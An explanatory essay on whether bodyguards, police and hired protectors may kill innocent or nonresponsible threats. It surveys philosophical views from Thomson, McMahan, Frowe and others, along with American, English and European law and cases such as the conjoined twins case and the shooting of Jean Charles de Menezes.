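# Bodyguards, police and hired protectors facing innocent threats

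## What is the problem with a paid defender killing an innocent threat?

An innocent threat is a person who will kill or gravely harm someone unless stopped, and who bears no moral responsibility for this. Philosophers often prefer the term "nonresponsible threat", because a person can be blameless yet responsible for a danger, as a careful motorist arguably is when her car goes out of control. Killing an innocent threat is harder to justify than killing a culpable attacker who sets out to commit murder, whom the victim or a passer-by may kill if nothing milder will stop him. Many people think that the victim of an innocent threat may kill to survive, but they are less sure that an uninvolved stranger may kill the threat for her. Bodyguards and police officers are neither victims nor uninvolved strangers. They are often in no danger themselves and may feel nothing for the person they protect,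 but protecting that person is their job.

### The well and the drugged driver

Suppose that Client is trapped at the bottom of a well, and the wind has blown another person, Threat, over the edge. If nobody acts, Threat will crush Client to death, but her body will break his fall and he will survive. Guard, whom Client has hired to protect her, stands safely at the rim with a gun that can vaporise Threat as he falls. Guard must either kill Threat or let Client die, because no less harmful action would save her.

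The Guard case adapts one from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which the person at the bottom of a well has a ray gun. Jeff McMahan's *Nonresponsible Killers* (2018) gives the gun to a disinterested third party outside the well. In this version, a villain has knocked two people unconscious and is about to throw one down on top of the other. The third party cannot get a shot at the villain, but he can disintegrate the falling person without any loss to himself. In Guard, the third party is under contract.

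*Self-Defense* (Judith Jarvis Thomson, 1991) gives a second case. A truck heads for someone standing in a meadow and turns whenever she turns. The driver is not to blame, because a villain has just injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane. Only an antitank gun will stop the truck, and firing it will kill the driver. Here too, we can suppose that Guard has the gun and Client is the one in the meadow.

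The driver chases Client, whereas Threat does nothing. Thomson thought this difference had no moral weight, though she expected that some readers who think agency matters would answer the two cases differently. *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker* (McMahan 1994) supports a similar view by comparing a roofer blown off a roof by a gust with a man who jumps from one on a hypnotist's command. Forces beyond their control send both toward the person below, and it is hard to see why she would be permitted to deflect only one of them.

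### Liability, lesser evil and prerogative

Killing someone normally violates a right, so if a killing is permissible, we need to explain why that right does not forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes two main explanations. The first is that the person is liable to defensive harm, meaning that in the circumstances he has no right against it and is not wronged by it. A would-be murderer, for example, cannot complain if his victim uses defensive force, has no claim to compensation and may not fight back. The second is a lesser-evil justification, which permits infringing someone's right because doing so prevents a much greater harm. For example, a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. That one person keeps his right to life, which is why many people think compensation is owed for his death,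 and why a small net gain would not be enough to justify killing him.

In the well case, one person dies whatever Guard does, so killing Threat brings no gain. Killing him would bring a gain if he were going to die soon anyway or had far less life ahead of him than Client, and McMahan allows for such exceptions. It would also do so if Client were a head of state whose death would start a war. But an ordinary client's life counts for no more than Threat's.

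Liability looks equally unpromising, since Threat has done nothing, but philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable. Some require blame. McMahan and Michael Otsuka require moral responsibility for the threat, which for Otsuka takes a sound mind, control over one's actions and awareness that they are dangerous. The driver is not of sound mind, and Threat has no control over his actions. On Thomson's theory, it is enough that the person will violate someone's right, so both men are liable.

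Liability and lesser evil are agent-neutral, so if either justifies killing Threat, it does so for anyone in a position to act. An agent-relative prerogative, by contrast, permits people to give their own lives, or the lives of those close to them, more weight than an impartial view would. Philosophers first used the idea to explain why people need not ruin their own lives to rescue strangers, and some now think it can also permit a person to kill someone who has kept all his rights. Client could appeal to this prerogative. The problem for Guard, the paid defender, is that his own life is not at stake.

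### May Client kill, and may a stranger?

Thomson thinks that Client may kill Threat and that any stranger at the rim may do it for her. She starts from the claim that Threat has no right to kill Client, and infers that Client has a right that he not kill her. If he lands on Client, he will therefore violate her right, although he is blameless and is not even acting. On Thomson's view, a person who is about to violate another's right to life no longer has a right that she not kill him, if only his death will prevent the violation. The same argument applies to the driver. This reason for permitting the killing doesn't depend on who does it, so a third party can act on it as well as the victim can. To the objection that Guard has no standing to choose between two faultless people, Thomson answers that if their equal innocence does not stop Client from choosing, it should not stop anyone else.

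The weak point is the claim that a falling body can violate a right. Stones have no right to kill people either, so critics ask whether a falling stone would violate rights too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches a reply that only moral agents have duties, which excludes stones, and that a person can fail in a duty without exercising agency, for example by forgetting a promised lunch. Another objection, from McMahan's 1994 article, bears more directly on bodyguards. Thomson accepts that defenders may not kill when something milder would work. It follows that a drugged man with a knife keeps his right to life if his victim is a martial artist who can disarm him, and loses it if she is not. If a bodyguard steps in, the man's rights will depend on the guard's training. McMahan thinks this shows that the theory is circular, because it derives the attacker's rights from a prior judgement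 about what the defender may do, when the rights were supposed to explain that judgement.

McMahan and Otsuka hold that normally neither Client nor Guard may kill Threat. As McMahan now summarises the argument they each published in 1994, it is wrong to kill an innocent bystander in the course of saving one other person, there is no morally significant difference between a bystander and a nonresponsible threat, and so it is also wrong to kill the threat. McMahan was more hesitant in his 1994 article. He considered a series of justifications for killing innocent attackers, found none fully convincing, and ended by suspecting that common sense may be incoherent on the point.

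Helen Frowe objected in *Defensive Killing* (2014) that killing a bystander is worse than killing a threat, because it uses the bystander as a tool, while killing a threat only removes him. McMahan answered in 2018 by replacing the bystander with someone who is in the way. A murderer stands behind an innocent person, and his intended victim has only a weak gun, so she must first shoot the innocent person to get a clear shot at the murderer. That killing does not use the innocent person, since the intended victim would be better off if that person were not there. It still seems wrong, and McMahan sees no difference that would make shooting Threat better.

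Frowe argues that Guard may kill Threat whether or not Client has hired anybody. Threat's own body will kill Client, and she thinks that people must bear greater harm to avoid killing directly than to avoid endangering others in other ways. Third parties may enforce that duty. When the threat is unintended, the duty does not require Threat to die, but it does require him to bear most of that harm, and inflicting the rest is justified as the lesser evil. McMahan replies that Threat cannot steer, so he is not about to breach any duty that others could enforce. He adds that because Frowe also believes that people must act on lesser-evil justifications, her view would oblige a disinterested stranger to kill Threat, which McMahan finds very hard to accept.

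McMahan also considers a case in which Threat has already landed, and Client is alive but has lost the use of a vital organ. A surgeon could save Client by taking Threat's organ. McMahan says that the surgeon may not do this, and infers that nobody was entitled to kill Threat a moment earlier, during the fall. He concedes that most people would probably accept the earlier killing and reject the later one, so much depends on which intuition deserves more trust. McMahan discounts the intuition about the fall because he thinks people confuse an excuse with a permission and apply to Threat what they rightly think about murderers. A reader who is surer about the fall can reply that the important difference is that the surgeon would be using Threat's body.

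Nancy Davis and Jonathan Quong defend Client's permission to kill Threat without claiming that Threat has lost any right. On the prerogative view, Client may favour her own life even if this infringes Threat's right to life. Threat may favour his own life too, so he may shoot back if he can, though Thomson denies this. A stranger at the rim does not have their own life at stake, which would explain why a stranger's shot seems harder to justify than Client's. McMahan illustrates the same difference with a case in which a bullet fired at a murderer will pass through him and kill an innocent person behind him. He thinks it is obvious that an impartial third party may not fire, and less obvious that the murderer's intended victim may not, though he rejects the appeal to prerogatives in self-defence.

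The limits of the prerogative are hard to specify. If Client may kill Threat because she values her own life more, why may a starving prisoner, in Thomson's example, not eat a baby that his jailers have put in his cell? Quong has proposed further principles to exclude such killings, but McMahan had objected in 1994 that any such principles would provide the real explanation, so the prerogative would explain little. Thomson also rejects the idea that the permission belongs to the victim alone, since whatever a person may do to save her own life, she may surely do to save someone she loves. But if the prerogative extends to loved ones for that reason, a man whom nobody loves because he is dull may lack a defender he would have had if he were charming.

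### What hiring could change

On Thomson's view, Guard does not need a contract to be permitted to shoot Threat. A passer-by may also shoot Threat, but does not have to. Being hired could turn this option into a duty. It would also remove Thomson's minor worry that someone who joins another person's fight may be meddling, although she thinks this worry no longer applies even when much less than a life is at stake. The contract does not change Threat's moral position.

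If McMahan and Otsuka are right, Client is not permitted to kill Threat, so Guard cannot be acting on her permission. She may have an excuse, since few people would blame someone at the bottom of a well for shooting the falling person about to crush her. But her excuse would come from the pressure of imminent death, which Guard is not under. Thomson observes that a third party can act inexcusably where the victim would have had an excuse. On the responsibility account, someone who is morally responsible for an unjust threat is also liable to defensive harm. Guard is sane, in control and aware of what the gun does, so it seems that Threat, or a friend of his at the rim of the well, could permissibly shoot Guard.

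Hiring matters most on the prerogative view, where Client may kill Threat but a stranger perhaps may not. Client may be able to authorize Guard to act on her permission, much as an agent signs on behalf of a principal. Alternatively, their relationship may give Guard a prerogative like the one people have on behalf of their families. The second idea has less to support it. McMahan wrote in 1994 that common sense clearly allows third parties to kill an innocent attacker only where they have some special relation to the victim, and his examples were a spouse and a child. A client is not much like either, and if charm is a poor ground for deciding who gets a defender, a fee hardly seems a better one. Both ideas would also apply to Threat if he employed a bodyguard. Two guards could then have equally good claims, one to shoot Threat and the other to shoot the first guard.

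The problem is harder when there are many innocent threats. McMahan imagines ten innocent attackers who threaten a single victim. He thinks most people would let the victim kill all ten, though he doubts that anyone may value her own life at more than ten times the value of each of theirs. He finds it implausible that a disinterested third party may kill ten people to save one. A defender of the proxy idea has to say whether Guard may kill as many people as the victim may, or only as many as a third party may. It is hard to see how a contract could give Guard the victim's limit when none of the ten signed it.

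All such agency answers work only if Client herself has a permission to kill, but two other answers do not depend on that. One appeals to role morality, the view that occupying a professional role can change what a person may or must do. The other appeals to public authority, the standing of officials to act in the name of everyone under their jurisdiction. Either could matter even if McMahan and Otsuka are right that Client may not kill, because each offers Guard a reason that does not come from her. That reason would still have to outweigh the right to life of a man who has done nothing. A police officer's role may also count against shooting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that parents and police officers, who have a particular duty to keep us safe, seem to wrong us more than other people would if they harm us. An officer at the rim has that duty to both Client and Threat.

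## What does the law allow police officers and private guards to do?

Thomson and McMahan disagree about whether Client may kill, but both treat the drugged driver and the falling man alike. American and English law treats them differently. Legislators and judges have long dealt with attackers who are children, psychotic or acting under threats, and their rules cover the driver fairly well, but they do not seem to have considered cases like the falling man.

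### Attackers whom no court would convict

Most American states have drawn on the Model Penal Code, a model statute completed in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. *Model Penal Code section 3.04*, the rule on self-defence, lets a person use force against someone if he believes it immediately necessary to protect himself from that person's "unlawful force". He may use deadly force only to prevent death, serious bodily harm, kidnapping or rape, and usually not if he knows he can retreat in complete safety.

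Under the *Pennsylvania Crimes Code*, a man's force can be unlawful even if he has no idea what he is doing and so may commit no crime. The code defines force as unlawful if the person subjected to it has not consented and it is a crime or a tort (a civil wrong), or would be one "except for a defense" such as absence of intent, lack of mental capacity, duress or youth. The Nebraska Legislature (1972) enacted almost the same words. The main exception is force that the attacker has a privilege to use, such as a police officer's force in making a lawful arrest.

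Client may therefore fire at the truck, and so may Guard. New Jersey's statute on defending others, reproduced in Justia's *Use of force for the protection of other persons* (2023), allows a defender to use force if he could lawfully use the same force against a threat to himself, he reasonably believes that the person he is protecting could lawfully use it, and he reasonably believes that his intervention is necessary. Guard meets all three conditions, and so would a hiker with an antitank gun.

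It is harder to say whether the falling man uses unlawful force. A lawyer for Guard could point out that the definition treats lack of intent and lack of negligence only as defences, so a blameless collision still counts as unlawful force. But the definition covers force that someone employs, and section 3.04 covers force that someone uses. A man blown over an edge by the wind is not employing or using force. Crimes and batteries normally require a voluntary act, and Threat has not acted at all, so his fall is probably not unlawful force. It makes little difference if a villain throws him, as in McMahan's version of the case. The villain then uses unlawful force, but section 3.04 permits force only against the person using it, and that is not Threat.

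If self-defence does not cover the shot, Guard could try the Model Penal Code's "choice of evils" rule, which permits otherwise criminal conduct that avoids a greater harm. This is the lesser-evil justification in statutory form, and it fails here as it did morally, because killing one person to save one other avoids no greater harm. Client would face the same difficulty. A prosecutor might well decline to charge her, out of mercy or good sense, but the statute would still not permit what she did.

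The difference matters if both sides have bodyguards. Suppose the driver's bodyguard knows all the facts and takes aim at Guard. Guard has a privilege to fire at the truck, so his force is lawful and the driver's bodyguard may not shoot him. In the well case, on the reading above, Guard has no such privilege. His shot at Threat would be a crime, and Threat's bodyguard could lawfully kill him to prevent it. If the two cases are morally alike, the law is wrong about one of them.

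### The conjoined twins

The English case closest to the well case is *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), which the Court of Appeal decided in September 2000. Jodie and Mary, as the court called them, were infant sisters joined at the pelvis. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, so Jodie's heart pumped blood for both. Doctors expected the strain to kill Jodie, and Mary with her, within three to six months or perhaps a little longer. Separating them would give Jodie a good chance of a fairly normal life, but Mary would die within minutes. The parents, devout Roman Catholics, refused to consent to killing one daughter to save the other. The hospital asked a court whether it could lawfully operate anyway.

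In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), judges held two shipwrecked sailors guilty of murder for killing and eating a ship's boy, and in *R v Howe* (1987) the House of Lords refused to allow duress as a defence to murder. Lord Hailsham reasoned in *Howe* that a reasonable man might reflect that an innocent person's life is worth at least as much as "his own or that of his loved one". This comes close to denying the agent-relative prerogative. English courts later accepted a defence of "duress of circumstances", where danger rather than a person's threats overbears someone's will, but not for murder. English law is therefore harsher on Client than the philosophers who think she would at least have an excuse.

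All three judges nevertheless approved the operation. Michael Kirby, then a judge of Australia's High Court, said their reasons "could not have been more different". Lord Justice Ward relied partly on an analogy with self-defence. He said Mary was killing Jodie, although he thought it wholly inappropriate to call her an unjust aggressor. He imagined a six-year-old boy shooting everyone in sight in a school playground. The boy is too young for his acts to be unlawful, but Ward had no doubt that someone could lawfully kill him to defend the others. He saw no difference in essence between that and surgeons coming to Jodie's defence, and called the plea "quasi-self-defence".

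Ward reached the same result as the Model Penal Code for a different reason. The Code's American drafters reclassified the child's force as unlawful, while Ward accepted that it was not unlawful but held that this did not matter. He also suggested, very tentatively, that the boy was not morally innocent. For McMahan and Otsuka, that would depend on what a six-year-old understands about guns. Mary is a clearer case of an innocent threat, since she did nothing and could do nothing.

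The analogy seems to help Guard, because if the threat need not come from unlawful conduct, a falling man might qualify. But Ward did not want the ruling extended, and he listed the conditions for applying it. It must be impossible to save X without causing Y's death, and Y's continued existence must inevitably kill X within a short time. X must also be able to live independently, and Y must be unable to, even with medical help. Threat does not meet the last condition, since he will survive if Guard does not shoot.

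Ward also argued from the doctors' professional duties. They owed a duty to each child and could not fulfil both, so the law had to let them choose the lesser evil. Guard is not in that position. He has undertaken to protect Client, and he owes Threat the same duty everyone does, not to kill him. A police officer at the rim of the well is more like the doctors, since the officer has a duty to protect both. But Ward favoured Jodie because Mary was beyond help, and an officer could not say that about Threat.

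Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity, a defence he thought could apply without an unjust aggressor. He took its conditions from the Victorian judge Sir James Stephen: the act must be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, go no further than is reasonably necessary, and inflict no evil disproportionate to the one avoided. One objection in *Dudley and Stephens* was that nobody is fit to choose who should die. Brooke answered that Mary was, sadly, "self-designated for a very early death". Lord Justice Robert Walker thought that the operation served both twins' interests and that its purpose was not to kill Mary.

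Brooke also discussed an incident from the sinking of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987. A young man, frozen with cold or fear, stood on a rope ladder and blocked the escape of dozens of people in the water for at least ten minutes. An army corporal eventually told others to push him off, and nobody saw him again. The criminal lawyer John Smith believed a judge could distinguish this from *Dudley and Stephens* without much trouble, because the man had selected himself by not moving and, although not at fault, was preventing others from going where they had a right to go. Brooke thought similar reasoning would apply to bringing down a pilotless aircraft heading for a town, but Germany's Constitutional Court has since rejected a law permitting the destruction of hijacked planes with innocent people aboard.

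The example closest to the well case came from rabbis who advised the parents of conjoined twins in Philadelphia in 1977. Two men jump from a burning aeroplane, and one, whose parachute has failed, grabs the other's legs. The rabbis thought that if the working parachute cannot hold both, its owner may kick the other man away, because that man was already "designated for death". The clinging man is an innocent threat to the man above him, much as Threat is to Client, but he will die whatever happens. In all Brooke's examples, the killing either saves many people or shortens a life that is about to end. The ruling does not extend to killing a healthy innocent person to save one other, and the judges' reasons mostly count against extending it that far.

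### Police officers

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and its second paragraph sets out when state agents may use lethal force. The force must be "no more than absolutely necessary" for one of three purposes: defending any person from unlawful violence, making a lawful arrest or preventing an escape, or quelling a riot. As with the Model Penal Code, it is doubtful that the first purpose covers the falling man, since a fall is hardly violence by the person who falls. The case of a psychotic man with a knife is easier, because the courts focus on what the officer believed about the danger, and the officer may be right that a knife attack is under way.

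The leading case is *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995). British soldiers in Gibraltar shot three IRA members who they wrongly believed were about to detonate a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights held that state agents may justifiably act on an honest belief if they have good reasons for it at the time, even if it turns out to be mistaken. The court did not blame the soldiers, but found by ten votes to nine that the authorities had breached Article 2 in planning and controlling the operation.

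In the United States, people who sue over police violence usually rely on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) concerned Edward Garner, a 15-year-old who ran from a burgled house in Memphis. An officer who was reasonably sure that Garner was unarmed shot him in the back of the head as he climbed a fence. State law allowed officers to use all necessary means to stop a fleeing suspect. The Supreme Court held that an officer may not use deadly force against a fleeing suspect unless it is necessary to prevent the escape and the officer has probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to someone.

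The general test, from *Graham v. Connor* (1989), is whether the force was reasonable from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene. The relevant facts include the severity of the suspected crime, whether the person poses an immediate threat, and whether he is resisting or trying to escape. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a long queue and hurried out, which an officer found suspicious, so the officer stopped the car. Other officers thought Graham was drunk, ignored the explanation and handcuffed him. He suffered a broken foot and other injuries. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply the test.

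The Supreme Court of the United States applied that test in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). Roberto Felix, a police officer, stopped Ashtian Barnes outside Houston over suspected toll violations. Barnes had no licence with him, and when Felix told him to get out, he restarted the car. As it began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and fired two shots into the car without being able to see inside, killing Barnes. He fired the first shot two seconds after stepping onto the sill. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, during which Felix was clinging to a moving car, and ruled in his favour. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this "moment-of-threat" rule and returned the case to them. It held that courts must consider all the circumstances, including earlier events that could make the same conduct look more threatening or more innocent.

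The justices left open whether it counts against an officer that he created the danger himself, for instance by jumping onto the car. That question matters for innocent threats because an officer who corners a confused man may provoke the lunge that he then shoots to stop, when trying to calm the man might have prevented the lunge.

None of these tests requires the threatening person to be responsible for the threat before deadly force may be used. An officer who knew that a villain had drugged the driver could not cite a serious crime by the driver, but the immediate threat to Client's life would probably be enough. What the officer knows about a person's mental state can still matter as evidence of what the person is likely to do, or of whether something short of shooting would work. It does not appear to give the person any extra protection once the threat is clear and no alternative remains.

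Such cases may make up a noticeable share of police killings, though the available figures do not measure them directly. The Washington Post recorded more than 10,000 fatal police shootings in the United States from 2015 through 2024 and classed about one in five as related to mental illness. It did so if news reports indicated that the person had a history of mental health problems, had expressed suicidal intentions, or was in mental distress at the time. The count leaves out deaths from restraint or stun guns.

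The label does not reliably show whether someone was responsible for his actions. Someone with a long history of depression may know exactly what he is doing when he fires at an officer, and someone suicidal may threaten nobody but himself. Reporters will also miss psychotic episodes that neither the family nor the police mention. The figure of one in five therefore shows that police often shoot people whose responsibility is in question, but not how many were nonresponsible threats.

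### Private guards

Early common law let people use force to defend members of their household, but it did not let just anyone defend a stranger. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone applied this right of defence to master and servant, as well as to husband and wife and parent and child. A servant could therefore fight for his master where a passer-by perhaps could not. American courts adopted a version of this restriction.

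The Model Penal Code abandoned the older rule that made the right to defend others depend on the defender's relationship to them. Under the modern rule, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-305*, anyone may defend another person regardless of their relationship. This gives a bodyguard the same power to use force as everyone else. The Hawaii State Legislature's *General Principles of Justification* lists separate sections for law enforcement, public duties and people with special responsibility for the care, discipline or safety of others, but none for hired guards. In the Model Penal Code, the corresponding provision on special responsibility covers people such as parents, teachers, doctors and prison staff.

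Some places give guards additional powers. South Carolina, for example, grants licensed guards a sheriff's power of arrest on the property they protect. This brings them closer to police officers, but the power comes from the state, and a client could not grant it by contract. A guard's licence may also let him carry a gun where other people may not. The gun makes him better able to kill in someone's defence, but the licence does not widen the circumstances in which he may do so.

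The ordinary rules may even restrict a bodyguard more than a stranger. Under a Hawaii statute, if a client must retreat rather than use deadly force, and the defender knows that retreating would make the client completely safe, the defender must first try to get the client to leave. A bodyguard usually plans the client's escape routes, so he is more likely than a stranger to know of one. By contrast, section 3.04 does not require public officers to abandon their duties because someone resists.

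A bodyguard can also mistake a lawful arrest for an attack, for example when two detectives in ordinary clothes drag his client towards a car. Under an older approach, a defender had only the rights of the person he helped, so if the client had no right to resist, neither did the bodyguard. *§ 19.01 General Rule*, a section of a criminal-law treatise, reports that the overwhelming majority view in the United States now lets a defender act on reasonable appearances. The bodyguard's training may be evidence of what he could reasonably believe, but his job gives him no separate permission to intervene.

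The UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN congress on crime adopted in Havana in 1990, allow officers to use firearms to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Officers may also use them to prevent a particularly serious crime involving grave threat to life, to arrest a person who presents such a danger and resists, or to stop his escape. They may use firearms only when less extreme means are insufficient, and may shoot to kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

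The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers (2010), which security companies sign, has the same provisions as the Basic Principles on defence and grave crimes, but omits those on arrest and escape. Under the code, a guard may therefore shoot to stop an attack but not to catch the attacker afterwards. If a state formally authorises guards to help with law enforcement, the code requires them to follow the rules for police and, at a minimum, the Basic Principles.

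Neither document requires the threat to be unlawful. Read literally, the phrase "imminent threat of death" covers Threat as well as the driver. But the code of conduct does not authorise anything that national law forbids, so Guard could follow the code's wording and still face a murder charge.

### Jean Charles de Menezes

An innocent threat is different from a person who is no threat at all, though both are blameless. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016) describes how London police came to kill a man who threatened nobody. On 7 July 2005, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on the city's transport network. Two weeks later another group tried and failed to do the same, and police feared they would try again the next morning.

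Intelligence linked one suspect, Hussain Osman, to a flat at 21 Scotia Road. Jean Charles de Menezes lived at number 17 and used the same street door. When he left for work on 22 July, the specialist firearms team had not yet arrived to stop him, so surveillance officers followed him onto a bus. They described him as "a good possible likeness" and, a few minutes later, as "not identical". The control room still seems to have believed they had identified Osman.

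The commander told the surveillance officers to stop de Menezes outside Stockwell underground station, then withdrew the order because the firearms team had caught up. By then de Menezes was inside, walking calmly in a thin denim jacket and carrying nothing. Officers ran after him onto a train and pinned him to his seat, and two of them shot him several times in the head.

Prosecutors found too little evidence to charge any individual officer over the shooting of Jean Charles de Menezes, but they prosecuted the police commissioner's office as an employer, and a jury convicted it of a health and safety offence. De Menezes's cousin complained to the European Court of Human Rights that English law had protected the officers too generously, because a person who honestly believes that he must use force can plead self-defence even if the belief is unreasonable. In English law, unreasonableness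 matters mainly as evidence that the belief was not honest. The court found that the English test did not differ significantly from the approach it had taken since *McCann*. It held by 13 votes to four that the United Kingdom had not breached its duty to investigate, according to its press release on *Armani da Silva v. the UK* (2016). An American court hearing a Fourth Amendment claim would instead ask whether a reasonable officer could have made the same mistake.

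On all the accounts of liability discussed so far, de Menezes kept his right to life. Even Thomson, who does not require fault, requires that the person really be about to violate someone's right. The officers' legal protection came entirely from their mistaken belief that they were stopping a mass murderer, and whatever can be said for them morally also depends on that mistake. Guard cannot appeal to a mistake, because he knows that Threat is innocent and will kill Client. If somebody had hidden a live bomb in de Menezes's clothes, de Menezes would have been an innocent threat, and the officers would have been wrong only about his guilt.

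### What legal permission leaves open

An acquittal does not mean that a killing was right. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) distinguishes justifications, where the circumstances make the conduct socially acceptable, from grounds that exclude criminal responsibility, where the conduct remains criminal but the person does not deserve blame. Duress and lack of mental capacity belong to the second group. English law has no clear-cut division between the two, and John Smith pointed out that a successful defendant is not guilty either way. The distinction matters for a bodyguard because one person's excuse does not normally permit anyone else to help that person.

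The American definition of unlawful force does not settle the moral question about the driver either. It groups his force with a murderer's, which is roughly what Thomson argues for and McMahan denies, but legislators may have had reasons unrelated to the driver's rights. Defenders can seldom tell within seconds whether an attacker is psychotic, drunk or pretending, and some victims would die if the law made defenders find out first. Someone could accept that as a good reason for the rule and still think that Guard, who knows about the drug, wrongs the driver by killing him.

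The judges in the twins' case acknowledged this gap. Ward called his court one "of law, not of morals", and Brooke thought it was not equipped to choose between the sincerely held philosophies that divided the public over the operation.

The law also leaves open what a defender owes afterwards. The Metropolitan Police apologised to de Menezes's family and agreed to an ex gratia payment, which does not depend on legal liability. If he kept his right to life, his family had a moral claim to compensation whatever the officers believed. Whether the driver's family would have a similar claim against Guard depends on whether the driver lost his right to life, and a criminal court need not decide that. One heading in Hawaii's chapter on justification reads "Justification a defense; civil remedies unaffected", but tort law has its own privilege of self-defence, which would usually defeat a claim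 by the driver's family.

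## Can a client pass on their own permission to kill?

The law gives a hired guard no more freedom to kill an innocent person than it gives a passer-by. Hiring could still matter morally if Client has a permission to kill Threat that strangers lack, and if she can pass it on to Guard. People often pass on permissions. They let solicitors sign for them, appoint relatives to vote in their place and send friends to collect parcels that the friends have no claim to. Client's permission is harder to pass on. On the prerogative view, she has it because the life at stake is her own, and hiring Guard doesn't change whose life is at stake.

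The question arises only on the prerogative view, because Thomson thinks Guard needs no authority from Client, and McMahan and Otsuka think Client has none to pass on.

### Vesting a permission in a proxy

Suppose you and two strangers are drowning, and you can save either yourself or both of them. Most people think you may save yourself. In *Vesting Agent-Relative Permissions in a Proxy*, Bazargan-Forward (2018) starts from this case and asks whether you can "vest" your permission in a proxy, who could then do for you what would otherwise be wrong for her to do. Suppose you are too weak to reach the only lifebelt, but a lifeguard you employ can throw it either to you or to the two strangers, who can share it. A disinterested lifeguard ought to throw it to the strangers. If vesting works, your lifeguard may throw it to you.

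The obvious objection is that such permissions cannot be transferred. An agent-relative permission refers to a particular person, and without that reference it would be a different permission. You may favour your life because it is yours. The lifeguard may likewise favour hers, but she is standing on the beach, in no danger. Your reason therefore seems to have no force for her. If it did, it would appear to be an agent-neutral reason, which would apply to everyone else on the beach as well.

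Bazargan-Forward replies that vesting is possible, and he explains it through the structure of rights in general. Some terms from Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist of the early twentieth century, make the reply easier to follow. Hohfeld distinguished a privilege, the freedom to do something, from a power, the ability to change what people may do. A householder has both, since she may enter her house and can also let a plumber enter. The plumber uses the permission, but it depends entirely on facts about her, because it is her house and she can send him away again.

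Client's permission similarly involves two roles, the person who may act and the person whose life gets extra weight. The objection assumes that the same person must always fill both. A defender of vesting thinks that Client has a power to give Guard the first role while keeping the second, so that Guard may give extra weight to Client's life. Guard doesn't need to care about her, and the passers-by acquire no permission because she hasn't given them one.

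Bazargan-Forward also claims that people have a right to vest their permissions in this way. One argument for such a right is that the prerogative would otherwise be worth most to the strong and the well armed. A good swimmer could use it where a poor swimmer could not, and someone at the bottom of a well could use it only if they had a ray gun. If morality lets people care specially about their own survival, it seems odd that only those who can reach a weapon should be able to act on that permission.

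The strength of that argument depends on why people have the prerogative. One explanation is that morality should not demand too much of the person who has to act. Requiring Client to lie still and be crushed while she holds a ray gun demands far more than requiring Guard to lower his gun, since he stands to lose only a client and perhaps a job. On this explanation, Client has little to vest, because the reason for her permission disappears once somebody else does the shooting. Another explanation is that morality protects each person's special stake in her own life, which is the same whoever fires. Vesting makes good sense on the second explanation, but we can't use the drowning case to decide between them, because the person who acts in it is also the person who would die.

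### From saving to killing

Even if vesting works for the lifeguard who throws you the belt and lets two people drown, it may not work for Guard, because he would kill someone.

Vesting cannot give Guard more permission than Client has. Most people would say that you may not drive a motorboat over a third swimmer, even if that is your only way to reach safety. If so, you can't authorise a lifeguard to do it for you. So Guard's permission depends on how much Client's own permission covers. Suppose, as a simplification, that she may count her life as *k* times as important as a stranger's, and that killing a person is *d* times as hard to justify as failing to save one. She may then save herself rather than two strangers if *k* is at least 2, but she may kill one innocent person to save herself only if *k* is at least *d*. If *k* is 3 and *d* is 5, the lifeguard may throw her the belt, but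 Guard may not shoot. A disinterested stranger must count both lives equally, so his *k* is 1. On any view that treats killing as worse than letting die, he may not kill one innocent person to save another.

Some philosophers think that no value of *k* would be enough, because a person's own interests never weigh more heavily against someone else's rights than a stranger's interests would. Hosein finds the opposite view very implausible. He points out that he may not steal more money from you to benefit himself than to benefit a stranger. If he is right, vesting might still let a lifeguard favour her employer, but it would be irrelevant to shooting people. Quong and others would say that money is a poor guide to cases where a life is at stake. Perhaps it is, but if a starving man may take a loaf, it seems that a friend or a stranger may take it for him, and then the permission is not agent-relative.

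The lifeguard's permission to save her employer may also have a simpler explanation. Frowe (2019), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, argues that agreements to save one person in preference to others can justify an exception to the usual duty to minimise harm when saving people. On this explanation, the lifeguard may throw you the belt because we have reason to respect your agreement with her, and no permission needs to pass from you to her. The intuition that she may save you could be a response to the agreement, so it is weak evidence for vesting. It is even weaker evidence for vesting a permission to kill, since an agreement about whom to rescue doesn't settle whom one may shoot.

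The comparison with the householder also fails in the well case. The householder can release the plumber from his duty to stay out because he owes it to her, but Client cannot release Guard from his duty not to kill Threat, because he owes it to Threat. A defender of vesting can reply that Threat keeps his right, but Client's stake in her own life justifies Guard in infringing it, as it would justify her if she fired the gun. I think this is the best reply available on the prerogative view, and it is consistent. But it means that how strongly Threat's right protects him against Guard depends on an arrangement between two other people that he may know nothing about.

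### Fabre, Nozick and Frowe on transfer

Cécile Fabre's *Permissible Rescue Killings* (2009) applies a similar idea to defence in general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view, only the victim has the right to use defensive force at first, and a rescuer may use force only if the victim has transferred that right. This applies to a passer-by who shoots a murderer as well as a bodyguard who shoots a falling man. Thomson thinks no transfer is needed, because a stranger's permission to kill an attacker goes "hand-in-hand" with the victim's.

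Thomson's account is more natural for murderers, since someone who comes across a man stabbing a sleeping woman doesn't need a right from her before he can intervene. Fabre's account fits better where the permission is personal, and she is among the philosophers who think a prerogative can justify harming people who are not liable. But "transfer" may be too strong a word, because someone who transfers a car no longer has it, while a client who hires a bodyguard may still defend herself. The client seems to share her permission with the bodyguard, as the householder does with the plumber.

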